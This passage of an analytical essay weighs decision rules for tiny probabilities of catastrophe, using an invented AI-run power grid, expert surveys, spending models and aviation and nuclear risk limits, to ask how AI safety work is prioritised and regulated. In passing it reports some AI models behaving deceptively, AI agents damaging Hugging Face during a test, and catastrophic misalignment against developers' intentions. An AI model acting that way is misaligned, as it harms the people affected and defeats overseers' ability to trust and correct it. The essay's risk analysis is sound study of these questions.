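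Timid theories can also make today's choices depend on ancient history. The simplest way to avoid fanaticism is to put an upper limit on the value of the world, but then the value of helping people now depends on how close the world already is to that limit. Beckstead and Thomas point out that ending extreme poverty could be almost worthless if enough good things had happened in distant galaxies long ago. Wilkinson makes the same objection using ancient Egypt, and defends it against later criticism in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*.

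### Replies to fanaticism

The simplest objection to fanaticism is that it is too absurd to be true, to which Wilkinson replies that people's intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one experiment, mock jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic loss. These results are a good reason to distrust the feeling that a 1 percent risk is negligible, but they are weaker evidence about a chance of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, because nobody has shown that ignoring such a chance is a mistake.

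A better reply is that fanaticism conflicts with principles at least as attractive as those used to defend it. In the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if this happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* explains that each possible prize adds $1 to the expected winnings, so the total is infinite. The paradox depends on the prizes having no limit. If the casino could pay at most $1.1 trillion, the expected winnings would be only about $41.

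Suppose the prizes are units of real value instead of dollars, with no upper limit. The game is then better than every prize it could give, so a player who had just won would want to give up the prize, however large, to play again. This conflicts with the seemingly obvious principle that an option is better than another if it is better than every possible result of the other. By that principle, the game would be better than itself. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every reckless theory leads to a conflict of this kind, even if it does not use expected value.

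They also show that, under very weak assumptions, a reckless person would prefer any chance of an infinite good to any finite good. Such a person could rule out a wild scheme for producing infinite happiness only by showing that it was impossible, not just unlikely to work.

People often defend expected value on the grounds that someone who makes the same kind of choice many times will average close to the expected value. The philosopher Bradley Monton objects that people live only once, and not long enough for a gamble with odds of 1 in a trillion to pay off. Wilkinson responds that moral choices involve countless people, whose gambles can average out even if one person's cannot. But if a billion people each took an independent gamble with those odds, the chance that any of them succeeded would be only 1 in 1,000. If they all supported the same speculative research, their gambles would succeed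 or fail together, so they would not average out.

Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* argues that the more general objections to moderate views apply to fanatics too. Tarsney (2026) holds in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* that reasonable people can differ in how they treat extreme risks, but that the most sweeping forms of both fanaticism and its opposite are irrational. *Summary: Against Anti-Fanaticism* describes one reason to allow this range, Tarsney's proof that a fully general rejection of fanaticism leads to circular preferences.

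Tarsney's position seems right, since every alternative has serious problems. For catastrophes, however, the arguments somewhat favor fanaticism. One way to avoid fanaticism about losses is to put a limit on how bad things can get. Beckstead and Thomas find this harder to believe than a limit on how good things can get, since an extra year of suffering seems to matter just as much when there has already been a lot of it. Someone who accepted such a limit might also let a disaster become a million times worse to make it very slightly less likely.

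### Ignoring very small probabilities

A more practical way to avoid fanaticism is a de minimis threshold, a probability below which a decision rule treats an outcome as impossible. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested the idea in 1714. Monton revived it in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), arguing that people who always maximise expected value will sometimes end up poor and close to death for no good reason.

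Another philosopher, Nicholas Smith, defends ignoring very small probabilities by pointing out that people cannot calculate with unlimited precision. The accepted rule lets us ignore outcomes with a probability of zero. Smith argues that any workable rule must allow a margin of error, so we may also ignore outcomes with a probability very close to zero. Wilkinson replies that this new rule would need a margin of error too. If we may ignore probabilities below one in a billion, we may also ignore those below two in a billion, then three, and eventually all of them.

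Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* bases its case instead on the quality of the evidence, which often cannot distinguish a very small probability from zero. This is a good reason to ignore the mugger, who offers no evidence except his word, but a weaker reason to ignore a failure that engineers have not tested for. If their evidence can't distinguish 1 in a trillion from zero, it may not distinguish 1 in a trillion from 1 in a million either, and rounding down to zero would mean choosing the most reassuring of these figures.

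The main difficulty with thresholds is that the same danger can be above or below the threshold depending on how people group the outcomes. Suppose that the grid's operators ignore any probability below 1 in 10,000:

| How the operators describe the risk of catastrophe | Probability | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Per action | 10⁻¹² | No |
| Per day | 10⁻⁶ | No |
| Per year | 3.65 × 10⁻⁴ | Yes |
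| Per ten years | 0.36% | Yes |
| Per year, on a hundred identical grids | 3.6% | Yes |

Operators who reviewed the risk every day would never spend anything on it, but they would be willing to spend up to $365 million on the same risk if they reviewed it once a year.

*Some thoughts on fanaticism* uses seat belts to illustrate the same problem. A driver's lifetime chance of a fatal crash is about 1 in 100, which averages 1 in 5 million per trip over 50,000 trips. Someone who ignored all risks below 1 in a million on each trip would never wear a seat belt, although reducing a 1 in 100 risk of death is well worth the small effort.

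The natural solution is to group all similar risks over a lifetime, or over the whole period in which an AI system is in use. But it is unclear where the grouping should stop. If a hundred companies each ran a system with a yearly risk of 0.9 in 10,000, every company could ignore its own risk. Their combined yearly risk would be about 0.9 percent, with a 50 percent chance of at least one catastrophe within 77 years. A regulator would have to add up the risks across companies, even though each company had followed its own rule.

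Grouping also matters within a single decision. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, describes a game that pays a random whole number of dollars between −1 and some large number. If the largest prize is $20,000, each result has a probability of about 1 in 20,000, which is below the operators' threshold. The average prize is about $10,000, so the game is clearly worth playing. But someone who ignored every result below the threshold would have nothing left to consider. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that rules of this kind always depend on how people divide up the possibilities.

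Beckstead and Thomas suggest a fix called tail discounting. It ranks all the outcomes from worst to best, rather than looking at each one separately, and ignores both ends of the ranking, for example the worst and best 1 in 10,000, except to break ties. This gives a sensible answer in Pruss's game. For the grid, the yearly risk of 3.65 in 10,000 would count as about 2.65 in 10,000, so the operators would pay up to about $265 million to remove it.

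Even so, the repaired rule gives no weight to a daily risk of 1 in a million. It also implies that saving one life with a probability slightly above the threshold is at least as good as creating 10⁸⁰ happy lives with a probability slightly below it.

In *Against the De Minimis Principle* (2020), the philosophers Björn Lundgren and Orri Stefánsson reject all thresholds, arguing that a threshold either leads people to ignore risks they clearly shouldn't, including the certain death of a person, or is too demanding for people with limited information to use. People can end up ignoring a certain death if it could happen in many ways, each with a probability below the threshold. Suppose that a factory's fumes give each of 10 million people a 1 in a million chance of dying. Each person's risk is far below a threshold of 1 in 10,000, but about ten people will die, and the chance that nobody does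 is only about 1 in 22,000.

People who ignore probabilities below a threshold can also lose money for certain. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance of a heatwave this summer, and a heatwave would bring a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $1 trillion blackout. The grid's operators have an insurance contract that covers the blackout and costs them $1 million if there is a heatwave and nothing otherwise. The overall chance of a blackout is 1 in 100,000, which is below their threshold, so they ignore it. They count only the contract's expected cost of $10,000, and pay $1,000 to cancel it.

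If the heatwave comes, the chance of a blackout rises to 1 in 1,000, above the threshold, so they buy the same cover for $2 million. If it doesn't come, they have paid $1,000 for nothing. Either way, they would have been better off keeping the contract. Decision theorists call a series of trades like this a money pump. Operators could avoid this one by foreseeing that they would want the insurance back. But they would then be planning around their own rule, which suggests that the rule is a poor guide to what they care about.

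It also matters for safety work whether a threshold applies to the size of a risk or to the amount by which a measure would reduce it. A measure that removed a quarter of the grid's yearly risk would lower it by 0.9 in 10,000, which is below the threshold. If the threshold applied to reductions, operators who judged four such measures separately would reject all of them, even if together they would remove the risk completely.

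Despite these objections, a threshold can be useful for deciding what to analyse first, because nobody has time to calculate the expected value of every remote possibility. It is much less useful as a final judgement on a danger that somebody has already identified, particularly one that recurs every day.

### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

Thresholds reduce the weight given to a small chance of catastrophe. Many people want to give it more weight, because they would rather accept a certain loss of $365 million than an uncertain loss with the same average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists this risk aversion as one of four main challenges to the standard theory.

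The standard theory explains risk aversion by distinguishing value from utility. A person's first $1,000 may matter more to them than their hundredth, so losing half their wealth hurts more than gaining the same amount would help. This explanation is less convincing for lives, since the hundredth life saved is worth as much as the first.

The philosopher Lara Buchak developed an alternative, risk-weighted expected utility theory, which changes the weight of the probabilities. For a gamble with one bad and one good outcome, its value is

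u(bad) + r(p) × [u(good) − u(bad)]

where *p* is the probability of the good outcome, *u* measures how good each outcome is, and *r* is a function that describes the person's attitude to risk. The calculation starts from the bad outcome, which the person is sure to do at least as well as, and then adds part of the possible improvement. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) is lower than *p*, the person is cautious and gives the improvement less weight.

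The grid gets through a year without a catastrophe with probability 0.999635. If r(p) = p², the catastrophe has a weight of 1 − 0.999635², or about 7.3 × 10⁻⁴, which is twice its probability. In general, a small probability *q* of disaster has a weight of 2q − q², or almost exactly 2q. Using this function is equivalent to imagining that the year happens twice, independently, and judging the gamble by the worse of the two results.

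With this function, the catastrophe counts as a loss of about $730 million a year instead of $365 million. The contained deviations count as about $376 million instead of $365 million, because their yearly cost is so predictable. Someone with this attitude would therefore consider the catastrophe almost twice as serious as the contained deviations, although the expected losses are equal.

This modest aversion to risk doesn't by itself settle which measure to fund. Suppose the operators can afford either better training, which would prevent a tenth of the contained deviations, or an extra barrier, which would reduce the chance of catastrophe by 4 percent. The training would save an expected $36.5 million a year and the barrier $14.6 million. Doubling the barrier's figure to reflect the aversion to risk gives $29.2 million, so training is still better. If the barrier reduced the chance by 6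 percent, doubling would raise its figure from $21.9 million to $43.8 million, and the barrier would be better.

Risk aversion of this strength therefore changes the choice only when the expected benefits are within about a factor of two. Uncertainty about the probability is often much larger than that. On the grid, a 1 percent chance that a key assumption was wrong could raise the estimated risk by up to 28 times. Operators would usually learn more about what to fund by checking that assumption than by debating the exact form of *r*.

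Buchak's theory can also give less weight to preventing a catastrophe that is already likely. If r(p) = p², a measure that lowers the chance of disaster from 1 percent to zero counts for about twice its expected value. If a measure lowers the chance from 99 percent to 98 percent, the chance of avoiding disaster rises from 1 percent to 2 percent. *r* then rises only from 0.0001 to 0.0004, so the measure counts for 3 percent of its expected value. A cautious person who thought disaster was nearly certain would see the measure as unlikely to help, and might prefer to spend the money on improving people's remaining time.

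The theory also doesn't avoid fanaticism. With r(p) = p², a 1 in a million chance of a great benefit has a weight of only 1 in a trillion. But Beckstead and Thomas point out that a large enough benefit can still make up for this if value has no limit. For losses, the problem gets slightly worse, because tiny chances of disaster have twice their usual weight.

### Precautionary rules

Some decision rules rely less on probabilities, or ignore them. A strong version of the precautionary principle prohibits an activity until its supporters show that it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that forgoing an activity can also be dangerous, so a rule that forbids every option with some risk of serious harm forbids all of them, including doing nothing.

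In *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), Sunstein defends a narrower principle for catastrophic harm. Under this principle, governments should take even very unlikely catastrophes seriously, starting from their expected harm. They may then pay extra for a margin of safety, much as people buy insurance that costs more than its average payout. But they should also consider how much a precaution costs and what new risks it creates. For the grid, this gives a result much like Buchak's, except that officials choose the size of the margin instead of deriving it from a function.

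*The Precautionary Principle* (2014), by Taleb, Read and colleagues, sets out a stricter rule for a smaller group of dangers. These are risks of "ruin", meaning irreversible harm that could spread through a whole system, such as the destruction of the world's ecosystems. They argue that benefits cannot make up for a risk of ruin, and that people who want to take such a risk should have to prove that what they propose is safe. They would apply the rule to genetically modified crops, which could spread worldwide, but not to small-scale nuclear power, whose accidents they consider local.

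Their main argument is that if an activity carries the same risk of ruin every year, the chance of surviving it approaches zero in the long run. At the grid's yearly risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 31 percent over 1,000 years and 97 percent over 10,000. A country can recover from a $1 trillion loss, so the grid's catastrophe would not count as ruin. Extinction would, because it is permanent and no later gains can compensate for it.

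This is a good reason to avoid taking the same small risk of ruin repeatedly. But the argument depends on the risk staying constant. If a technology started with a 0.1 percent yearly risk and engineers halved it every ten years, the total chance of ruin would be about 2 percent, however long people used it. That could still be far too high, but ruin would no longer be almost certain in the long run.

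The rule also needs a lower limit on probability. If any possibility of ruin were enough to trigger it, the rule would lead to the same results as fanaticism, and a mugger could stop any activity by claiming that it would destroy the world. Taleb and colleagues therefore have to rely on judgements about which dangers are plausible, and people who disagree about AI often disagree about those judgements.

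Precautions can carry catastrophic risks of their own. Suppose that the operators replaced the grid's AI agents with people as a precaution, and the yearly chance of a catastrophe rose from 3.65 × 10⁻⁴ to 5 × 10⁻⁴ because people reacted more slowly. Similarly, stopping AI research could prevent an accident, but it could also delay defences against some other danger or leave the field to less careful developers. We can't use the precautionary principle to determine whether it would, because that is a factual question.

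A defender of precaution can reply that people understand the old risks better than the new ones. Operators may have decades of records on human mistakes on power grids but only a year or two of records on AI agents. This is a reason to introduce new systems gradually and keep a way to reverse the change, but it does not justify assuming that the older system is safe.

### Where the rules disagree

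The table shows the most that someone following each rule would pay each year to eliminate each of three dangers with the same expected loss.

| Rule | 1% yearly chance of losing $36.5 billion | 1 in 2,740 chance of losing $1 trillion | 1 in a trillion chance of losing $365 quintillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value with no limit on losses | $365 million | $365 million | $365 million |
| Expected value with losses limited to $100 trillion | $365 million | $365 million | $100 |
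| Ignoring yearly probabilities below 1 in 10,000 | $365 million | $365 million | Nothing |
| Risk-weighted, with r(p) = p² | $726 million | $730 million | $730 million |
| Avoiding ruin | No special rule | No special rule | Possibly any price |

At 1 percent and at 10 percent, the rules differ by at most a factor of two. None of them would justify refusing to spend $100 million to remove the first danger. The rules still agree in the middle column, but only because the threshold applies to yearly probabilities. If the threshold were 1 in 10,000 per day, the threshold rule's entry in that column would be zero.

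When the chance of catastrophe is 1 in a trillion, answers about how much to pay to prevent it range from nothing to any price. The disagreement is partly about how much the loss should count. A loss of $365 quintillion is more than 3 million times the yearly output of the world economy, so the figure makes sense only if it stands for something like the lives of all future generations. Someone who doubts that these lives should count so heavily can reject the large payments without ignoring any probability.

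Most published estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe are far above 1 in a trillion, so a government deciding whether to act on them would not need to settle the argument about fanaticism. A single person or project may still need to, because one contribution might change the overall risk very little. If the chance of a catastrophe is 10 percent and a project reduces it by a billionth of its size, the chance falls by 1 in 10 billion. By expected value, the project could be worthwhile if enough lives were at stake, but a threshold that ignores changes this small would rule it out. The same threshold would also rule out each of a million similar projects, even if together they would reduce the risk by a thousandth of its size.

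## Whether rare failures should come first in AI safety work

Governments and companies that take a small chance of catastrophe seriously still have to decide what to work on first. To do that, they need to compare how much expected harm the next dollar or hour of work on each problem would remove, not just how bad the worst case would be.

Saeri and colleagues cite ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, as advising organisations to divide their effort in proportion to expected harm. That is a reasonable start when nobody knows which measures work, but it can waste money once that is known. For example, if one risk has ten times the expected harm of another, and $1 million would remove either 1 percent of the larger risk or half of the smaller one, spending the money on the smaller risk would prevent five times as much expected harm.

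### Two programmes for the invented grid

On the invented power grid, catastrophes and contained deviations each cost an expected $365 million a year. Suppose the operators can afford only one of two equally priced programmes. The first would halve the number of serious deviations. Because every catastrophe starts with a deviation, this would also halve the expected cost of catastrophes, saving $365 million a year in total. The second would cut the share of deviations that spread from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. It would save about $329 million a year on catastrophes but almost nothing on contained deviations, which would still happen once a day.

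The programme aimed at ordinary failures comes out slightly ahead, but the ranking can change once work begins. If the operators had already improved containment tenfold, halving deviations would save only about $201 million, because catastrophes would already be rarer. A second tenfold improvement would save only about $33 million.

These figures also leave out model error. If there is a 1 percent chance that the safeguards share an undiscovered flaw, and a 10 percent yearly risk of catastrophe if they do, the expected loss rises by about $1 billion a year. The table shows each programme's yearly savings in millions of dollars, depending on whether it also reduces the risk from a shared flaw.

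| Programme | Contained deviations | Catastrophes, as calculated | Shared flaw | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve deviations of every kind | 182.5 | 182.5 | 500 | 865 |
| Halve deviations, but only kinds that the safeguards always catch | 182.5 | 0 | 0 | 182.5 |
| Tenfold better containment that leaves the flaw in place | 0 | 329 | 0 | 329 |
| Tenfold better containment that also covers the flaw | 0 | 329 | 900 | 1,229 |

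The second row could describe a company that fixes the mistakes it sees most often. The third and fourth could describe companies that add another safeguard, built on the same AI model in the third row and on a different model in the fourth. In this example, dealing with shared causes matters far more than whether a programme targets frequent or rare failures. The order stays the same if a shared flaw would mean a yearly risk of only 3.65 percent, and the best two totals then fall to about $550 million and $660 million.

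### The case for putting rare failures first

Operators can learn from frequent failures. If engineers studied each deviation on the grid and lowered the remaining rate by 1 percent every time, the rate would fall by more than three-quarters within a year. Operators cannot learn about catastrophes this way, because the grid has only about one every 2,740 years.

After some catastrophes, nobody would be able to act on what was learned. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, call a catastrophe existential if humanity could not recover from it, which includes a permanent dystopia as well as extinction. They argue that people should ask in advance what could go wrong, because it may be too late to act once more advanced systems exist.

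Companies also have less reason to prevent rare disasters than frequent faults. Suppose the company running the grid is worth $10 billion and would have to pay for any damage it caused. It would pay the full $365 million a year for damage from contained deviations. But a $1 trillion catastrophe could cost it no more than the $10 billion it has, so its expected loss from catastrophes would be only $3.65 million a year. Better containment would save the public about $329 million a year and the company about $3.3 million. The company would probably work on deviations without encouragement, so a regulator or charity might do more good by paying for containment.

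Narayanan and Kapoor discuss this kind of market failure in *AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay that expects AI to spread gradually, as electricity did. American steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies once competed by neglecting safety, because other people bore the costs and customers could not judge the danger. Regulation ended this by making the companies bear these costs. Narayanan and Kapoor are fairly hopeful about AI because self-driving companies with poor safety records have done badly. Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, while the more cautious Waymo took the lead.

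But car crashes are frequent, and it is usually clear which car was involved. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that markets have worked less well for social media, where researchers still disagree about how much harm the companies' algorithms cause. Markets would probably do even worse with rare catastrophes, because a careless company can look as safe as a careful one for decades. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed gave AI developers and governments most of the responsibility for reducing the risks, but thought that users and the public were the most exposed to them.

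Finally, a rare failure can become more likely when conditions change or somebody tries to cause harm. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which researchers changed an AI system for designing medicines so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical weapons, though only as designs. Years of safe use in medicine would not have revealed this danger.

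A risk can also grow because more people become able to misuse a technology, even if nobody becomes more dangerous individually. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the skills and equipment to create new pathogens. If each had an independent 1 in a million chance of attempting an attack in a given year, the yearly chance of at least one attempt would be about 3 percent. If AI raised the number of people to 3 million, that chance would be 95 percent. The rate per person is made up, and most attempts might fail.

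### The case against

Rare failures are hard to learn from, so it is also hard to know whether work on them is succeeding. If the grid's operators halved the number of deviations, they would soon notice the monthly count fall from about 30 to 15. But a containment programme that achieved nothing would still have a 69 percent chance of going ten years without a spreading deviation, so it could easily look like a success. In the table, the best containment programme saves more than halving deviations of every kind would, but only if it has at least a 70 percent chance of working. Tests with artificial deviations could give some earlier feedback.

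Another objection is that people may spend their effort on dangers that do not exist. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and more research could settle the question. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor put in the same category catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI causes a disaster by acting against its developers' or users' intentions.

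They also think that dangerous systems would usually fail in minor tasks first. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down long before anyone trusted it with an important decision. They accept that some AI models already behave deceptively, but see this as an engineering problem that developers can work on during testing and use.

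The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the idea that people can give speculative risks low priority or need not prepare for risks that are not yet immediate. The asteroid example supports this reply. Astronomers had reason to keep measuring because they were uncertain, and 2 percent was the right figure for planning until they had better data. The grid's possible shared flaw is also speculative in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, but it accounts for most of the expected loss from catastrophes. Their distinction therefore supports doing research before taking expensive measures, but it is a poor reason to ignore the risk.

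The attack on Hugging Face is evidence for both sides. OpenAI's agents did the damage during a test, so a rule against relying on systems until they are shown to be reliable would not have prevented it. But the attack was a limited failure that gave people a chance to correct the problem before a worse failure happened.

Narayanan and Kapoor are also concerned about the harm that AI already does or may soon do without any disaster, through discrimination, job losses, surveillance and the concentration of power. They argue that if AI is a normal technology, these problems matter far more than the catastrophic ones. But the two groups overlap. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, the experts thought that five risks would still have more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 even after practical countermeasures: the centralisation of power, inequality and unemployment,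 environmental harm, dangerous capabilities, and the use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks.

Particular policies can still create a conflict. If a government allowed only a few companies to build powerful models, it could watch them more closely. But more businesses would then depend on each model, so one flaw could affect more of them at once. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, by which they mean preparing society to limit the damage from many kinds of shocks. Their proposals include early warning systems, compulsory incident reporting, whistleblower protection, and stronger defences against cyberattacks. Most of these would help whether or not AI turns out to be a normal technology. They admit that one group of these proposals, which includes releasing more models openly, could make a superintelligence harder to control.

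In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restrictions need a stronger justification when nobody has yet shown that the harm will occur, especially if a less restrictive alternative, such as resilience, could also reduce the risk.

On the grid, resilience could mean backup power for hospitals and equipment for restoring electricity quickly. If this halved the damage from any catastrophe, it would save about $182.5 million a year on the calculated risk and $500 million on the possible shared flaw. The total of about $680 million is less than the two best programmes in the table would save, but the operators would not need to know what might cause the catastrophe. That makes resilience a good investment against disasters from which people can recover, though it does much less about extinction,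 where only prevention helps.

### Does attention to extreme risks crowd out present harms?

Critics also worry that talk of catastrophe distracts people from present problems. *Big Bang, Low Bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this idea in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain.

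Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI threatening humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Everyone then rated the dangers and benefits of AI. The first experiment had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 from each country, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

The existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing an existential disaster, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not make people think AI was less capable of causing immediate harms. That rating also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, although the increase in the third could have been due to chance after correction for the number of hypotheses tested. In every group in the third experiment, people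 thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

One result fits the critics' view. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after the same correction. In the third experiment, the rating instead rose by 0.11 points. The reported figures imply a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, so a large fall is unlikely.

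This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not immediately make people care less about present harms. It is weak evidence about budgets, because people can worry about two problems at once, but money spent on one is not available for the other. The experiments did not measure whether research funders, journalists or legislators neglect one subject when they take up the other, or what effect years of alarming headlines would have.

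Emphasising extreme risks may also fail to build lasting public support for safety work. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not led to lasting public action, and find that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise concern more. Measures against rare failures might therefore win more support if they also reduced everyday harms, as halving the grid's deviations would.

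### How much spending could be justified?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones starts from the roughly $10 million at which American government agencies value a life when they judge safety measures. By that standard, removing a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country's yearly output of about $85,000 per person. He compares this with Covid-19, when Americans lost nearly 4 percent of GDP while responding to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent, though he does not claim that the response was the best one possible.

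In his model, spending x reduces the risk of extinction δ as follows:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of it that spending could remove, and α is how effective the spending is. In the central case, the risk is 1 percent over ten years, and spending could remove half of it. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Counting only people alive today, Jones concludes that society should spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years to lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

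He also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including initial risks between zero and 2 percent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, and it was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the simulations. In 33 percent, the best level was zero, mostly because the risk was low or spending did little to reduce it.

However, the March 2025 version of the model seems to contain a mistake. In the central case, spending a year's GDP lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person, but it costs $85,000. Even the first dollars spent, which do the most good, return only about 40 cents each. The equations appear to include the benefits of ten years of spending but only one year of lost consumption.

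If we count all ten years of lost consumption and leave everything else unchanged, the results depend heavily on the initial risk:

| Risk over ten years without spending | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0 |
| 2.4% | Just above 0 |
| 5% | 8% |
| 10% | 16% |

With a 1 percent risk, counting one future generation as well would justify spending about 3 percent of GDP. A 1 percent risk alone therefore does not justify very large spending, as Jones suggests, but the higher figures that many AI researchers give could, and people disagree most about those figures. The effectiveness of spending is also a guess, since nobody has measured how much a billion dollars of safety research reduces extinction risk. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he could not say exactly what the right number was.

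Philosophers Shulman and Thornley also argue, from ordinary cost-benefit analysis, that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. They distinguish this argument from longtermism, which gives great weight to people who may live in the distant future. They do not think democratic governments can base policy on longtermist arguments, which can imply that people today should make extreme sacrifices.

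### How older industries set limits

Regulators in older industries often set limits on how likely a failure may be, and make them stricter as the harm gets worse. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives the American aviation regulator's guidelines for failures of aircraft systems:

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Distress and possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ |
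| Hazardous | Serious injury or death of a few people | About 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ |

The last figure comes from the Concorde programme in the 1960s. British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and that faulty systems caused a tenth of them. They therefore wanted system failures to cause fewer than one accident in 10 million flight hours. Checking every hazard together was impractical, so they assumed at most 100 kinds of catastrophic failure and allowed each an equal share of that rate, 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

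The limit is less strict than it may sound. A thousand aircraft that each flew 3,000 hours a year for 30 years would fly 90 million hours. One kind of failure with a probability of exactly 10⁻⁹ per flight hour would have about a 9 percent chance of happening in that time, but 100 such kinds would cause an average of nine crashes. Aviation is safe partly because many failures are much rarer than the limit requires.

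Besides a low calculated probability of catastrophic failure, the FAA requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe and that engineers check for common-cause failures. A calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen. The FAA considers it impractical to quantify crew mistakes, so it asks whether people could realistically do what the design requires.

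The invented grid's catastrophe rate is about 4 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, roughly 40 times aviation's limit for one kind of catastrophic failure, even though a grid catastrophe would be a far greater loss than an aircraft. Building the monitor and the limiter on the same AI model would also break aviation's rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe.

Nuclear regulators use a similar scale. The NRC, which regulates American nuclear power, describes a proposed framework in which frequent events must have very small consequences, but rarer events may have larger ones. A curve shows the highest acceptable frequency for each radiation dose. The NRC took the doses from existing limits and the frequencies from international guidance and engineering judgement, so the curve is partly a matter of choice. Plants also need several layers of protection because the calculated frequencies are uncertain.

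According to the NRC, one American goal is to keep the chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. At that rate, 100 reactors would average one such accident a century. Core damage does not always release much radiation. Canada, Finland and Sweden set stricter limits for large releases, between 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million a year.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive set out a more general approach in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It considers a yearly risk of death above about 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public, unacceptable in nearly all circumstances, and a risk below 1 in a million broadly acceptable. Between these levels, companies have to reduce the risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. This is similar to judging spending by what the next dollar would achieve, but it gives extra weight to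 safety. The grid's operators might have to improve containment even if it cost somewhat more than the $329 million it would save.

The Executive also suggests that an accident killing 50 or more people should happen less than once in 5,000 years at a single site. The grid's calculated risk of 1 in 2,740 would exceed that limit if a catastrophe killed 50 people.

### Limits for AI

AI companies have mostly set thresholds for what a model can do before it needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) both work this way. For example, a model might cross a threshold if it could substantially help someone make a biological weapon, and the company would then have to restrict access or add protection. Neither framework sets a maximum acceptable yearly probability of catastrophe.

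xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 does include numbers. One of its criteria is that a model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 requests for restricted information in a test. But this limits how often the model misbehaves, not the chance of a disaster.

Governments have not set a numerical limit either. Under the European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies should estimate the probability and severity of serious harms and decide in advance which risks they will accept, but the code sets no common numerical limit. California's 2025 law on advanced AI defines a catastrophe partly by its size, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage from one incident. The risk must also be "foreseeable and material," but the law does not specify a probability for either term.

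Capability thresholds have a practical advantage, because developers can test what a model can do before they release it. But two companies could put a model in the same category and add safeguards, while one accepted a yearly risk of 1 in 100 and the other 1 in a million. Outsiders couldn't tell the difference from the category alone.

The gap between AI and older industries could be very large. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave most of the risks they considered a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe over five years, or about 1 in 50 a year. That chance is 100 times the British guideline for an accident killing 50 people, and the catastrophes in the survey could kill a million. Saeri and colleagues use 10 percent only to compare risks, not as a limit on what is acceptable, and the estimates may be far too high. But they would have to be more than 100 times too high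 for the risks to meet even the British guideline.

A regulator could derive a limit for AI as the British did for Concorde. If it tolerated a total risk of 1 in 10,000 a year and divided this equally among ten companies, each with ten possible routes to catastrophe, the limit for each route would be 1 in a million a year. No company could confirm by testing that it met this limit, since the rule of three would require 3 million years without a catastrophe. But designers could still use the limit. To meet it, the invented grid would need four independent safeguards as good as its present two, and its operators would have to show that the four did not share a flaw.
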